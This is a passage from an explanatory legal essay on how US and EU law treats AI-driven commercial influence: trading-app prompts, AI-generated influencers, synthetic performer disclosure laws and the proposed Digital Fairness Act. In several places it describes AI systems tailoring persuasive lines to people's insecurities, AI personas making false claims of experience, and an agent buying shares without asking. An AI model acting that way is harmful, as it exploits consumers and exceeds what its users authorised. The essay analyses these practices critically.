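Suppose a teacher uses a trading app to invest $5,000 that she will need next year for a deposit on a house. The app charges her no commission, but the broker that runs it earns about 50 cents from other firms each time she trades. One morning the app shows her the day's twenty most-traded shares, followed by five shares "picked for you", which the software chose based on her holdings and browsing. At noon it sends her a notification saying she has $400 in cash and asking whether she wants to buy shares in a battery maker. When she buys them, the app shows confetti falling down the screen.

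| Message | Call to action | Tailored to her | Points to particular shares | Probably a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-traded list | Weak | No | Yes, twenty | No |
| Personalised list | Moderate | Yes | Yes, five | Yes |
| Prompt to buy | Strong | Yes | Yes, one | Yes |
| Confetti | None | No | No | No |

A broker's list of most-traded stocks is the same for every customer, and the broker didn't choose its criterion for any particular one. In its 2023 rule proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, the SEC noted that a broker's pages of research, news, quotes and charts have generally fallen outside the definition of a recommendation. Such a list can still influence people. A legal clinic at Pace University told the SEC in 2021 that novice investors believe features such as lists of top movers are advice.

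The personalised list is harder to classify. The broker could say that it only sorted shares and never told her to buy any. That defence would work better if she had chosen the criteria herself, since the SEC puts customised alerts about a customer's own watch list in the same traditional category as research pages. But in 2001 the brokers' self-regulatory body, now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), gave an example in which a broker makes a recommendation by analysing a customer's online activity and then sending her specific suggestions to buy or sell. The words "picked for you" also make it hard for the broker to deny that it is suggesting something.

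The prompt to buy the battery maker's shares is almost certainly a recommendation. The broker would need a reasonable basis for thinking that a single company's shares suit money she needs within a year, and it probably has none. The prompt would be less tailored if the broker sent it to every user, but it would still urge people to buy one company's shares.

The confetti appears after the purchase and does not suggest another one. The SEC counts advice to day-trade as a recommendation even when the adviser names no share, but confetti proposes no plan that the user could accept or refuse. A message telling the user to trade again tomorrow to keep a "streak" alive would more plausibly count as recommending a strategy of frequent trading.

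Design prompts are hard to classify because the legal test concerns messages about what to trade, while design often affects how frequently people trade and how much risk they take. Suppose the broker shows confetti to a random half of its users, who then average 12 trades a month while the others average 10. Showing confetti to a million users would bring in an extra $1 million a month. The broker would know that the animation works, but nobody could tell which of the teacher's twelve trades it caused, and she chose all of them herself. Laws against fraud and misleading advertising still apply, but the broker makes no false claim by showing confetti.

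Customers therefore lose much of their protection when a message falls just outside the legal definition of a recommendation. A five-item list can trigger duties that a long, persuasive talk about diversification does not, and an animation that increases trading by a fifth may trigger none. Under the EU's test of material distortion, the animation's effect on the customer's decisions would at least matter. The trading app Robinhood told the SEC in 2021 that Regulation Best Interest did not apply to its self-directed model, and pointed out that the SEC had said so too. Brokers therefore have a reason to influence customers through design rather than advice.

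### The SEC's attempt to close the gap

According to Vinson & Elkins' *Algorithmic Allegiances*, the SEC voted 3–2 on 26 July 2023 to propose rules on how brokers and advisers use "covered technology". The rules would have applied whenever a firm used it while dealing with an investor, whether or not the firm had made a recommendation.

The proposal defined covered technology as any algorithm, model or similar analytical process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". This included language models, software that selects research to send investors based on their spending or browsing, and even a spreadsheet that uses past market returns to suggest how a client should divide her money. It excluded a web page that shows only an account's balance and past performance, and a chatbot that resets passwords.

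The SEC's definition of dealing with an investor covered almost any communication, including advertisements and game-like prompts, as well as trades that an adviser makes at its own discretion. It also covered indirect uses of a model, such as when a human broker emails an investor the model's suggestion. It excluded communications made solely to meet legal obligations or provide clerical support.

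Firms would have had to examine and test each technology for conflicts of interest, then decide whether any conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors'. If one did, they would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect. They would also have had to write down how they had done this, review their procedures at least once a year and keep records.

A broker that ranked shares by a formula like the shoe shop's could eliminate the conflict by setting the weight on its own profit to zero. It might neutralise the conflict by using profit only to break ties between equally suitable investments. The broker could also remove the confetti animation, or try a version that celebrates something other than trading and check that it does not increase the number of trades.

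### Why disclosure was not enough

The SEC worried mainly about scale, because an app can send the same bad advice to every user within minutes. A firm can create a conflict of interest unintentionally. In one of the SEC's examples, an algorithm compares investments using current fees for the firm's own products and outdated, higher fees for identical products from its rivals. It then favours the firm's products, although nobody designed it to.

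Brokers and advisers usually deal with conflicts of interest by disclosing them. The SEC doubted that disclosure would work for complex software that learns from each investor, because an accurate disclosure would be long, technical and always changing. Testing was an alternative, because a firm that can measure how a feature changes customers' behaviour can also measure whether it has removed the effect.

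The SEC cited one real case, a 2022 settlement with the broker Charles Schwab. Schwab had advertised robo-adviser portfolios with no advisory fee and a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". According to the SEC, Schwab had set in advance how much of each portfolio to hold in cash, at levels that guaranteed revenue for an affiliated company. The extra cash could reduce clients' returns when markets rose. The case illustrates the harm well, but it is weaker evidence for a new rule because the SEC used existing law to act against Schwab for failing to disclose the conflict.

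Both sides had already made these arguments in 2021, when the SEC asked the public about game-like features and other "digital engagement practices" and received more than 2,300 comments. Robinhood said that conflicts of interest were not new and that investors could navigate them with adequate disclosure. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, generally opposed new rules. The Pace clinic argued that push notifications with live prices lead people to check their portfolios and trade more than is good for them. The association of state securities regulators wanted guidance that focused on how technology affects investors' behaviour, regardless of its form. One user, a professional game designer, wrote that trading apps had drawn him from long-term investing into day trading, and that friends who used them talked "more like gamblers than actual investors".

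The Princeton book experiment casts doubt on Robinhood's faith in disclosure, because most people chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. People may be more careful with their savings than with a free e-book, but trading apps have far longer than one conversation to influence them.

### Objections to the proposal

Many critics objected to the definition of covered technology. In *SEC Proposes Rule to Eliminate or Neutralize Conflicts*, Ceresney, Chandrasekhar and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton considered it exceptionally broad and warned that it could cover a firm's internal Excel analyses. The law firm Willkie raised similar concerns about hedge funds' trading tools and private equity firms' spreadsheets.

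The proposal's breadth would also have raised the cost of compliance. Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* warned that firms would need extensive systems of governance and testing. The SEC had already said that simple tools needed only simple checks, such as seeing whether a spreadsheet gives weight to the firm's revenue, and that firms would have to eliminate or neutralise only those conflicts that put their interests ahead of investors'. That answers part of the objection, but a small adviser would still have had to examine and document dozens of spreadsheets to show that they were harmless.

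Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, said that the agency was in effect "banning technologies we don't like", as PLANADVISER's *SEC Proposal Would Require Elimination of Conflicts When Using AI* reports. William Birdthistle, who directed the SEC's investment management division, answered that he wanted to limit the rule to technology that forecasts and directs investing. Peirce exaggerated, because the proposal didn't ban any technology by name. But the SEC admitted that firms might be unable to keep using a model if they couldn't identify all its conflicts, and that identifying them could be difficult with a language model trained on much of the internet. It suggested adding features that explain the model's output or restricting who could use the model. In 2023, many firms might have found it more practical to give up the model.

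### The withdrawal and what it shows

By 2024 the SEC was planning to propose a revised version, but its leadership changed after that year's presidential election. On 12 June 2025 it withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others from the previous administration. According to the law firm Proskauer, most observers had already doubted that the new commissioners would adopt any of them. The SEC's notice of withdrawal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states only that the agency does not intend to issue final rules and would issue a new proposal before any future regulation. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, welcomed the decision and complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens".

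The withdrawal is poor evidence that technology that guides behaviour can't be regulated, because the SEC never put the rule into effect and dropped it alongside proposals that had nothing to do with AI. The criticism of the draft is more informative. The draft put a spreadsheet and an app tuned to increase trading in the same category, and distinguished them only in later steps, when a firm would already have paid for much of the compliance work.

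The SEC had considered narrower versions of the rule. One would have covered only brokers' use of technology in dealings that involve no recommendation, which Regulation Best Interest does not cover. Another would have spared firms some of the testing if they had no reason to believe that their data favoured their own interests. The SEC also asked whether to limit the rule to technology that provides advice or recommendations, but this would have excluded design features such as the confetti.

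A workable rule could use the firm's own measurements. If a broker earns money from each trade and tests how a feature affects trading, the rule could require it to report the result and justify any feature that increases trading. Brokers might respond by not testing, so the rule would have to require large apps to test. It would also need a fair comparison for each feature. An app with confetti would be compared with the same app without it, and a list of shares would be compared with the ranking the broker would produce if it ignored its own revenue. Nobody would have to decide what a perfectly neutral app looks like, which is the hardest problem for a rule about everything that "guides" behaviour.

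### AI advice since the withdrawal

The SEC has not proposed a replacement. In October 2026 the director of its investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that SEC examiners have been asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI.

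Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* explains that FINRA considers its existing rules to apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A chatbot that tells a broker's customer to buy a share therefore makes a recommendation, just as an employee would. The law firm Baker Donelson notes that FINRA has seen generative AI used for "personalization and recommendations", though summarising documents is far more common. This guidance does not restore the wider duty that the SEC proposed for design.

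Regulation Best Interest binds only brokers, so it does not cover general-purpose chatbots. Someone who gives investment advice for pay may have to register as an adviser, but the law exempts publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. That reasoning does not easily extend to a chatbot that asks the teacher about her savings and then names a fund for her.

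AI agents can also place the trades themselves. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms track what their agents do, limit what the agents can access and decide where a human should check their work. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, how he views advice and trading through such agents, and have brought up the accountability of both AI developers and brokers. If the teacher tells an agent to grow her deposit and it buys the battery maker's shares without asking, there may be no call to action for a regulator to examine. A firm that manages her money at its own discretion would normally owe her an adviser's fiduciary duty, but who owes that duty is less clear when she connects one company's agent to another company's trading app.

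## AI-generated influencers and American advertising law

A skincare company owes its customers much less than a broker does. It can recommend its most profitable cream to anyone, as long as its advertising is not deceptive or unfair. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both limits. It developed its guidance on endorsements with film stars, athletes and satisfied customers in mind, but companies can now create an endorser with AI instead of hiring one.

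### Who runs an AI influencer

An AI-generated influencer is a computer-generated persona that posts, gathers followers and promotes products or causes as a human creator would. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes the business. An agency, a studio, a brand or a single person invents a character with a name, an age, a home city and an interest such as fitness. Image and video models produce the same face across hundreds of posts, and a language model may draft captions and reply to private messages. Brands pay the operator for agreed posts, as they would pay a human influencer. The Barcelona agency The Clueless says its persona Aitana López has brought in up to $11,000 in one month.

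Operators have not always told people that an influencer was computer-generated. In April 2016, Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou began posting computer-rendered pictures of a young woman called Miquela on Instagram, without explanation. In February 2018 the account promoted a Prada fashion show in Milan. It did not reveal that Miquela was the product of a Los Angeles start-up until a staged "hack" that April, though many followers had already guessed. Guess ran an advertisement with an AI-generated model in the August 2025 print edition of *Vogue* and disclosed this only in small print.

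### When an advertisement is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive anyone or that the advertisement actually fooled anyone.

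A company can deceive without stating anything untrue, because an omission that leaves people with a false impression counts as deception. If an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A practice can be deceptive even if most people see through it. FTC staff explain that misleading "a significant minority" of consumers is enough.

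The American test requires a false impression, while the EU's test of material distortion depends on whether a practice impaired someone's choice. The chatbot that told the runner that people notice beginners' shoes may have impaired her choice without giving her a false impression.

### The Endorsement Guides

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) apply the deception test to endorsements. An endorsement is an advertising message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. The Guides are not law, so the FTC still has to show that an advertiser who ignores them has broken Section 5.

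Since 2023, the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* have covered any endorser who is or appears to be an individual, group or institution. When the FTC proposed this wording, one commenter suggested that it name virtual influencers if they were the target. The agency replied in its 2023 notice of the final version that it also wanted to cover writers of fake reviews and organisations that do not exist.

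Not everyone who appears in an advertisement is an endorser. An announcer who plainly speaks for a drug company isn't one, and neither are two actors playing shoppers in an obviously fictional scene. A company's cartoon mascot probably isn't one either. A persona with its own account, life story and followers is different, because people may think its posts express an independent opinion. That is harder to argue if everyone knows the persona is artificial, though they may still think that whoever runs the account chose the product on its merits.

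An endorser must disclose a material connection, which is a payment or other tie to the advertiser that would affect how much weight people give the endorsement. Free products and family relationships can count. Disclosure is unnecessary if the audience already expects the connection, as when a film star praises a snack in a television commercial. On social media, people often can't tell whether an influencer has a connection to the advertiser, so the influencer usually has to disclose it.

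The disclosure has to be unavoidable. A line on the influencer's profile page isn't enough, and neither is one that people see only after clicking "more", as in the FTC's case against the tea company Teami. FTC staff think "#ad" at the start of a post would probably work, but "#ambassador" is too ambiguous. They also warn influencers not to rely on a platform's disclosure tool without checking that people will notice the disclosure.

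The advertiser is responsible for deceptive endorsements and can be liable even when the endorser is not. It should tell endorsers what they must disclose, monitor their posts and correct any violations. Endorsers and advertising agencies are liable for claims that they know or should know are deceptive. An AI persona can't be sued, but InfoLawGroup's *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers* warns that its creators and the brands that use it can both be liable.

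A company with a good monitoring programme can sometimes blame a false claim on one rogue influencer. That excuse is much weaker when an agency writes everything an AI-generated influencer says. It might be somewhat stronger if a language model replies to followers automatically and invents a claim that nobody approved. But *AI, Influencers, and Liability*, by the law firm Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass, says regulators have signalled that companies remain responsible for marketing claims made through automated systems.

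### Why a persona cannot claim experience

Under the Guides, an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinions or experience. If an advertisement suggests that the endorser uses a product, the endorser must actually use it. A human influencer can meet this condition by using a face cream, but an AI-generated persona can't, so any caption in which its operator has it say "I use this every night" is false.

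Labelling the persona as artificial doesn't fully solve the problem. A disclosure has to be consistent with the rest of the message, and "I am AI" conflicts with "this cleared my acne". Someone who understands the label might still conclude that the cream clears acne, and the company needs evidence for that claim whether a person or an AI persona makes it.

The persona can still describe the ingredients and the price, or report what real people experienced. For example, an operator might write that 80 people tried the cream for six weeks and 50 of them had fewer spots, if that is true and fairly reflects what buyers can expect.

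### The rule on fake reviews

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took full effect on 21 October 2024, goes further than the Guides and, unlike them, is binding. It forbids a business to write, create or sell a testimonial that materially misrepresents that the person giving it exists, has used the product or had the experience described. A company that publishes someone else's false testimonial about its own product breaks the rule if it knew or should have known it was false. The rule applies whether a person or software wrote the testimonial.

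The rule's main advantage is that it lets the FTC seek fines for a first offence, which it usually can't do under Section 5 alone. In 2019, the FTC accused the skincare company Sunday Riley of having its employees set up fake accounts and review its products on Sephora's website. The settlement required the company to stop but not to pay anything. Under the 2024 rule, a court could impose a fine of up to $53,088 for each violation.

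The rule covers only messages that people are likely to take as the opinions or experience of a real customer, so it does not apply to a persona that simply holds up a bottle and lists its ingredients. A separate provision forbids buying fake followers to misrepresent one's influence for commercial purposes. An operator who buys a hundred thousand fake followers to attract sponsors would violate it, even if the persona also has millions of real ones.

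### One skincare post

Suppose an agency runs a realistic persona called Lena, which has 400,000 followers. A skincare company pays the agency $4,000 for a short video about a $60 serum. The agency produces ten versions of the last line, and software chooses one for each viewer. A woman who has been reading about acne scars late at night sees this version:

| Part of the post | Main federal requirement | Result |
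|---|---|---|
| Pictures of Lena's skin before and after | Images must not misrepresent the product's effect | Deceptive |
| "I've used this every night for six weeks" | The endorser must really use the product | Deceptive, and breaks the 2024 rule |
| "My acne is gone" | The company needs evidence of typical results | Deceptive |
| "It feels so light" | Opinions must be honest and based on experience | Probably deceptive |
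| "In a trial of 120 people, redness fell by a fifth" | The company needs sound evidence | Lawful if the trial supports it |
| "If you hate being in photos, start tonight" | None that clearly applies | Probably lawful |
| "#ambassador", visible after clicking "more" | The payment must be clear and unavoidable | Inadequate |

The pictures would be deceptive even without the words. In an example from the Guides, a website exaggerates the results of an acne treatment by putting stock photos of models with nearly perfect skin beside genuine testimonials. Lena's pictures are worse, because the serum never touched anyone's skin. A small label reading "AI-generated" would not change the impression that the pictures show what the serum does.

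"My acne is gone" is false as a report of experience, and it also suggests that other users can expect the same result. The company would need evidence that they can, and a disclaimer such as "results not typical" would not be enough. When the FTC tested similar disclaimers, people still thought the results were representative.

"It feels so light" is the least harmful of the false lines. Texture matters to people who put a product on their face every night, though the company might argue that the claim is not material because nobody buys a $60 serum over a casual remark about how it feels. Nobody has reported that the serum feels light. If ten real testers had, the agency could report that instead.

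Suppose the company corrects the post. The video now opens with "Paid ad" on the screen and in the voice-over. The company removes the before-and-after pictures and every claim about Lena's own skin, but keeps the trial result and the line about photos. The revised post deceives nobody about the serum, but the company still chose the line about photos because the viewer seemed ashamed of her skin.

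### Three facts a viewer may want to know

The viewer might want to know that the video is an advertisement, that Lena is artificial, and that software chose the last line for her. Federal law treats these facts differently.

| Fact | Federal advertising law | State synthetic performer laws |
|---|---|---|
| The post is an advertisement | Disclosure required unless obvious | Not covered |
| The persona is artificial | Disclosure required only if hiding it would deceive | Disclosure generally required |
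| The message is tailored to the viewer | No general duty | Not covered |

Whether it is deceptive to hide that Lena is AI-generated depends on what she is selling. Her complexion matters in a skincare advertisement because people may take it as evidence that the product works. The Guides also require a company that presents people as "actual consumers" to use real customers or disclose that they are not. But if Lena modelled an umbrella, the FTC would have to show that people took her for a human and that this affected their decision to buy.

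Tailoring an advertisement to particular people affects how the FTC judges its disclosure. In one FTC example, a company sends a foreign-language cholesterol advertisement to people whose online data suggests that they have high cholesterol and cannot read English. An English-only disclosure fails because the FTC considers whether those people could understand it. The company doesn't have to tell them why they received the advertisement.

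### New York's law

New York was the first state to require disclosure of synthetic performers in advertising. Cooley's *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 11 December 2025. It took effect on 9 June 2026. An advertiser that knows its advertisement contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose it. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that this duty applies whether or not anyone is misled.

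The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation intended to give the impression of a human performance by someone who is not an identifiable real performer. The definition covers creations made with generative AI or any other software algorithm, so it is broad enough to include personas like the early Miquela, which artists rendered without generative AI. It excludes obvious cartoons.

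The law exempts audio advertisements and those in which AI only translates a human performer's words. It also exempts advertisements for films, games and other expressive works, as long as they use the synthetic performer in the same way the work does. The newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that carry an advertisement aren't liable.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law does not specify whether a campaign counts as one violation or many. A company that runs 100 unlabelled advertisements would owe $496,000 if each counts separately, but only $1,000 if the whole campaign counts once, which is less than many brands pay for a single post.

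The wording also leaves some doubt about who has to comply. The duty falls on someone who deals in a product or service and "produces or creates" an advertisement for it. In Lena's case, the skincare company sells the serum and the agency makes the video. The company could argue that it didn't produce the advertisement, and the agency could argue that it doesn't deal in serum. A court would probably hold a company responsible for an advertisement it commissioned and approved, since otherwise companies could avoid the law by hiring an agency.

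### California's law

California followed on 16 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1050 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026). The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), sets no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws signed in 2026 do.

California's law is narrower than New York's in some respects, but it covers audio advertisements, which New York exempts. California's law applies only when the synthetic performer is prominent, for example because it demonstrates the product or delivers the sales message. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in June, had no such limit. The performer must also look or sound realistic and be made at least partly with generative AI.

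The disclosure must use words close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) lists the labels that platforms already have. Meta's reads "AI info", and an advertiser who used only that label would probably not comply, because it could equally describe a retouched background.

Violations of the California law count as false advertising under existing state law. The state can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, and customers who have lost money can also sue. If a court finds that an ad breaks the law, platforms and broadcasters that receive the court's order must remove the ad. New York's statute gives customers no express right to sue, and McDermott expects the attorney general or another state authority to enforce it (*New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*).

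A related bill, SB 1146, would have required a specific disclosure when an advertisement for a health product used an AI-generated health care provider. According to CalMatters' *SB 1146* (2026), a committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026. If the agency dressed Lena in a white coat, federal law would still offer some protection, because it requires an endorser who appears to be an expert to have the relevant expertise.

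### Enforcement so far

The FTC's recent enforcement has concentrated on ordinary fake reviews. Its template *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 22 December, warns companies that they may have broken the 2024 rule, but does not formally find a violation. The sample accusation is that a company rewarded employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family, and published reviews by people who had never used its products.

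The FTC has become more lenient towards the makers of AI tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of providing a tool that produced detailed reviews with little input from the user. Rytr agreed to stop offering it. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled that settlement, arguing that its complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation in AI. A company that publishes a false testimonial is still liable, but the maker of the software now faces less risk of FTC action. This change matters little for Lena, whose agency and sponsor are easy to identify, but it matters more when thousands of small sellers use the same tool to invent customers.

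### How the First Amendment limits these laws

The First Amendment limits how legislators can regulate AI personas in advertising. The *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech gives misleading claims no protection, so the government can ban Lena's claim to have used the serum. Restrictions on truthful advertising are harder to defend.

A complete ban on AI influencers would probably fail this test. Some mislead nobody, and a label would deal with most of the deception while restricting speech less. A state might defend a narrower ban, for instance on AI-generated doctors who recommend medicines, by showing that labels do not work in that setting.

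Courts usually apply a more lenient test to laws that require disclosure. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose that they might. Under this test, a state may require advertisers to provide purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

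Both synthetic performer laws have a good chance of passing this test. Whether Lena is human is a factual question, and the disclosure takes about five words. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a California disclosure rule for pregnancy centres partly because it was so cumbersome. A billboard reading "Choose Life" might have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

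California's legislators evidently drafted SB 1050 with *Zauderer* in mind. In the statute, they describe the label as a purely factual commercial disclosure and find that it is necessary to prevent deception. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports that the advertising industry opposed the law, arguing that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". That seems exaggerated for a short label, though the label would take up more of a six-second video than of a magazine page.

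The industry's better argument is that the laws aim to make synthetic performers less attractive to advertisers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored SB 1050, and the Governor of California presented it as protection for workers as well as consumers. If that is the aim, a court might doubt that preventing deception is the real reason for the label. But many consumer laws also benefit an industry or a union, and courts do not usually strike them down for that.

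New York's law is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it applies even when nobody is deceived. In *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers New York blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont had not claimed the hormone was dangerous, and the court held that consumer curiosity alone could not justify the label. An advertiser could argue that curiosity is also the only reason to label an artificial umbrella model. New York could reply that the law covers only figures designed to pass for human, so there is always some risk of deception. The same court later accepted calorie counts on menus and mercury labels on light bulbs, which suggests it would not read the milk case very broadly.

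A duty to disclose tailoring might also survive. Since 2025, New York has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A federal judge applied *Zauderer* and dismissed the National Retail Federation's challenge. Lena's post could carry a similar factual label, such as "We chose this message using your browsing history". A state could not as easily require "We chose this message because you seem insecure", since the company might sincerely dispute it.

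### Whether existing law is enough

Some critics of new legislation think ordinary advertising law can handle AI influencers. *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach*, from the Reason Foundation, argues that SB 1050 only identifies one kind of omission that existing standards can cover, rather than redefining deception. Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass point out that the same standards apply to marketing content whether or not AI helped produce it.

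This view is right about most of the original skincare post. Federal law already forbids the invented experience, the false pictures and the hidden payment, and a law aimed specifically at AI would add little except more fines. The view is less convincing about the fact that the persona is artificial. Without a specific law, a regulator has to show in every case that this would have mattered to buyers. A simple labelling duty avoids that dispute and lets companies know in advance what to do, although whether such labels make people harder to persuade is a separate question.

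Existing law and the new labels do little about the line on photos. The company could include every required disclosure in the corrected post and still use a woman's shame to sell her a serum. The FTC could argue that the company deceived her by hiding why she saw that line, but it would have to show that she believed everyone saw the same words and that the truth would have affected her decision to buy. The FTC might succeed, but the argument stretches the idea of deception.

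The FTC can act against unfair practices even if they create no false impression. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC has used this power against manipulative design. In 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using confusing buttons that led *Fortnite* players to make unwanted purchases.

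The injury condition is easier to meet than the European Union's threshold of significant harm. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Suppose the company shows its video to a million people. If 1% would buy the serum after seeing a neutral last line and 1.5% buy it after seeing the tailored one, tailoring produces 5,000 extra sales, worth $300,000. The FTC could add these buyers' losses together, but the EU's ban on manipulative AI would probably not apply because no single buyer lost much.

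But the buyers did receive a serum. If it works as advertised and they like it, the FTC would struggle to show that they lost $60 each, or anything. The shame is a more obvious injury, but under the 1980 statement, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC's unfairness case would therefore be strongest when the product is worthless or overpriced, but that is also when the agency is most likely to find a false claim and not need its unfairness power.

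Another obstacle is that the injury must be one people cannot reasonably avoid. A woman who watches the video can scroll past it, whereas a player who presses a confusing button has not agreed to pay. The 1980 statement may give the FTC an answer, because it describes the agency's role as stopping sellers who exploit "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". It also mentions undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as cancer patients sold fraudulent cures. Software that finds people at their most insecure might qualify, but embarrassment about acne is much less serious than terminal illness, and the serum is not a fraud.

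The closest precedent is the FTC's 1997 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, which it accused of unfairly using Joe Camel, a cartoon camel, to attract children to smoking. The case did not depend on any false statement in the ads. It ended in 1999 without a ruling, after a settlement between the states and the tobacco industry had banned cartoons from cigarette advertising. The FTC therefore never established that an appealing character can make truthful advertising unfair, even when the audience includes children and the product is addictive.

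State law may go further. In December 2025, New York gave its attorney general power over unfair and abusive business practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice can be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of someone's inability to protect their own interests. That definition fits the tailored line better than either federal test does, but courts have not yet decided how far it applies to advertising.

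Using these powers against truthful advertising would again raise First Amendment problems. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont had argued partly that the tailored pitches worked too well, but the Court held that a state may not burden speech for being "too persuasive".

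*Sorrell* leaves room for other laws. The doctors in that case were professionals who could assess the arguments they heard, and nobody was exploiting their shame. The Court also suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had protected the records against nearly all uses instead of singling out marketing. So a state that wanted to protect the woman with acne might do better to limit what companies can infer about anyone's insecurities, for any purpose, than to ban one kind of sales message. Such a law would apply both to software that writes Lena's last line and to a feed that decides when to show it.

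## The European Union's proposed Digital Fairness Act

A company can break European consumer law without deceiving anyone, for example by pressuring customers or exploiting their situation. The main rules come from the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the closest thing the EU has to a single law on commercial influence. It covers ranked lists of shoes, chatbots' sales talk and influencers' videos.

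On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. It is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the directive's general tests and adds new obligations. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty of these, many of them aimed at one technique or one kind of seller. The Commission evidently still wants one law for all commercial influence, but no longer thinks one test is enough.

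### What the current directive forbids

The directive applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based, and to its conduct before, during and after a sale.

A practice is misleading if it deceives people, or leaves out something they need to know, in a way likely to change their decision. The chatbot that falsely claimed foot doctors recommend a shoe would break this rule, as would one that hid the sponsor's payment from the runner. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulative AI, the directive does not require significant harm, so it applies even if the runner loses only the price of a pair of shoes.

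A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs people's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. Regulators can consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The lender's chatbot might be aggressive under this test because it waited for signs of distress before offering a loan. But "pressure" does not clearly describe a polite offer made at two in the morning to a man who did not know that the timing was deliberate.

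A general clause covers other practices, forbidding conduct that both falls short of the honest care people can expect from a business in its trade and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so regulators don't have to prove any effect on consumers.

### Why the average consumer is a poor benchmark

The average consumer is a hypothetical person in law who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice targets a particular group, regulators consider the group's average member instead. The standard protects honest sellers, who would otherwise have to check whether each advertisement could mislead its most gullible reader. It also assumes that many people see the same message.

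Suppose a shop's chatbot has fifty opening lines. Each would persuade 1 in 100 customers chosen at random, but the chatbot uses each line only on customers it predicts will be susceptible to it, and persuades 10 in 100. A judge who considers how any one line would affect an average customer will find it almost harmless, because that test leaves out the harm, which comes from matching lines to people.

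The law has made some progress on this problem. In 2021 guidance, the Commission suggested judging a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the individual who received it, though courts don't have to follow the guidance. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

The directive gives extra protection to groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal would add people in any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. The man who cannot pay his landlord might qualify, but the woman who is embarrassed about her acne probably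 would not, because her embarrassment is not grave enough.

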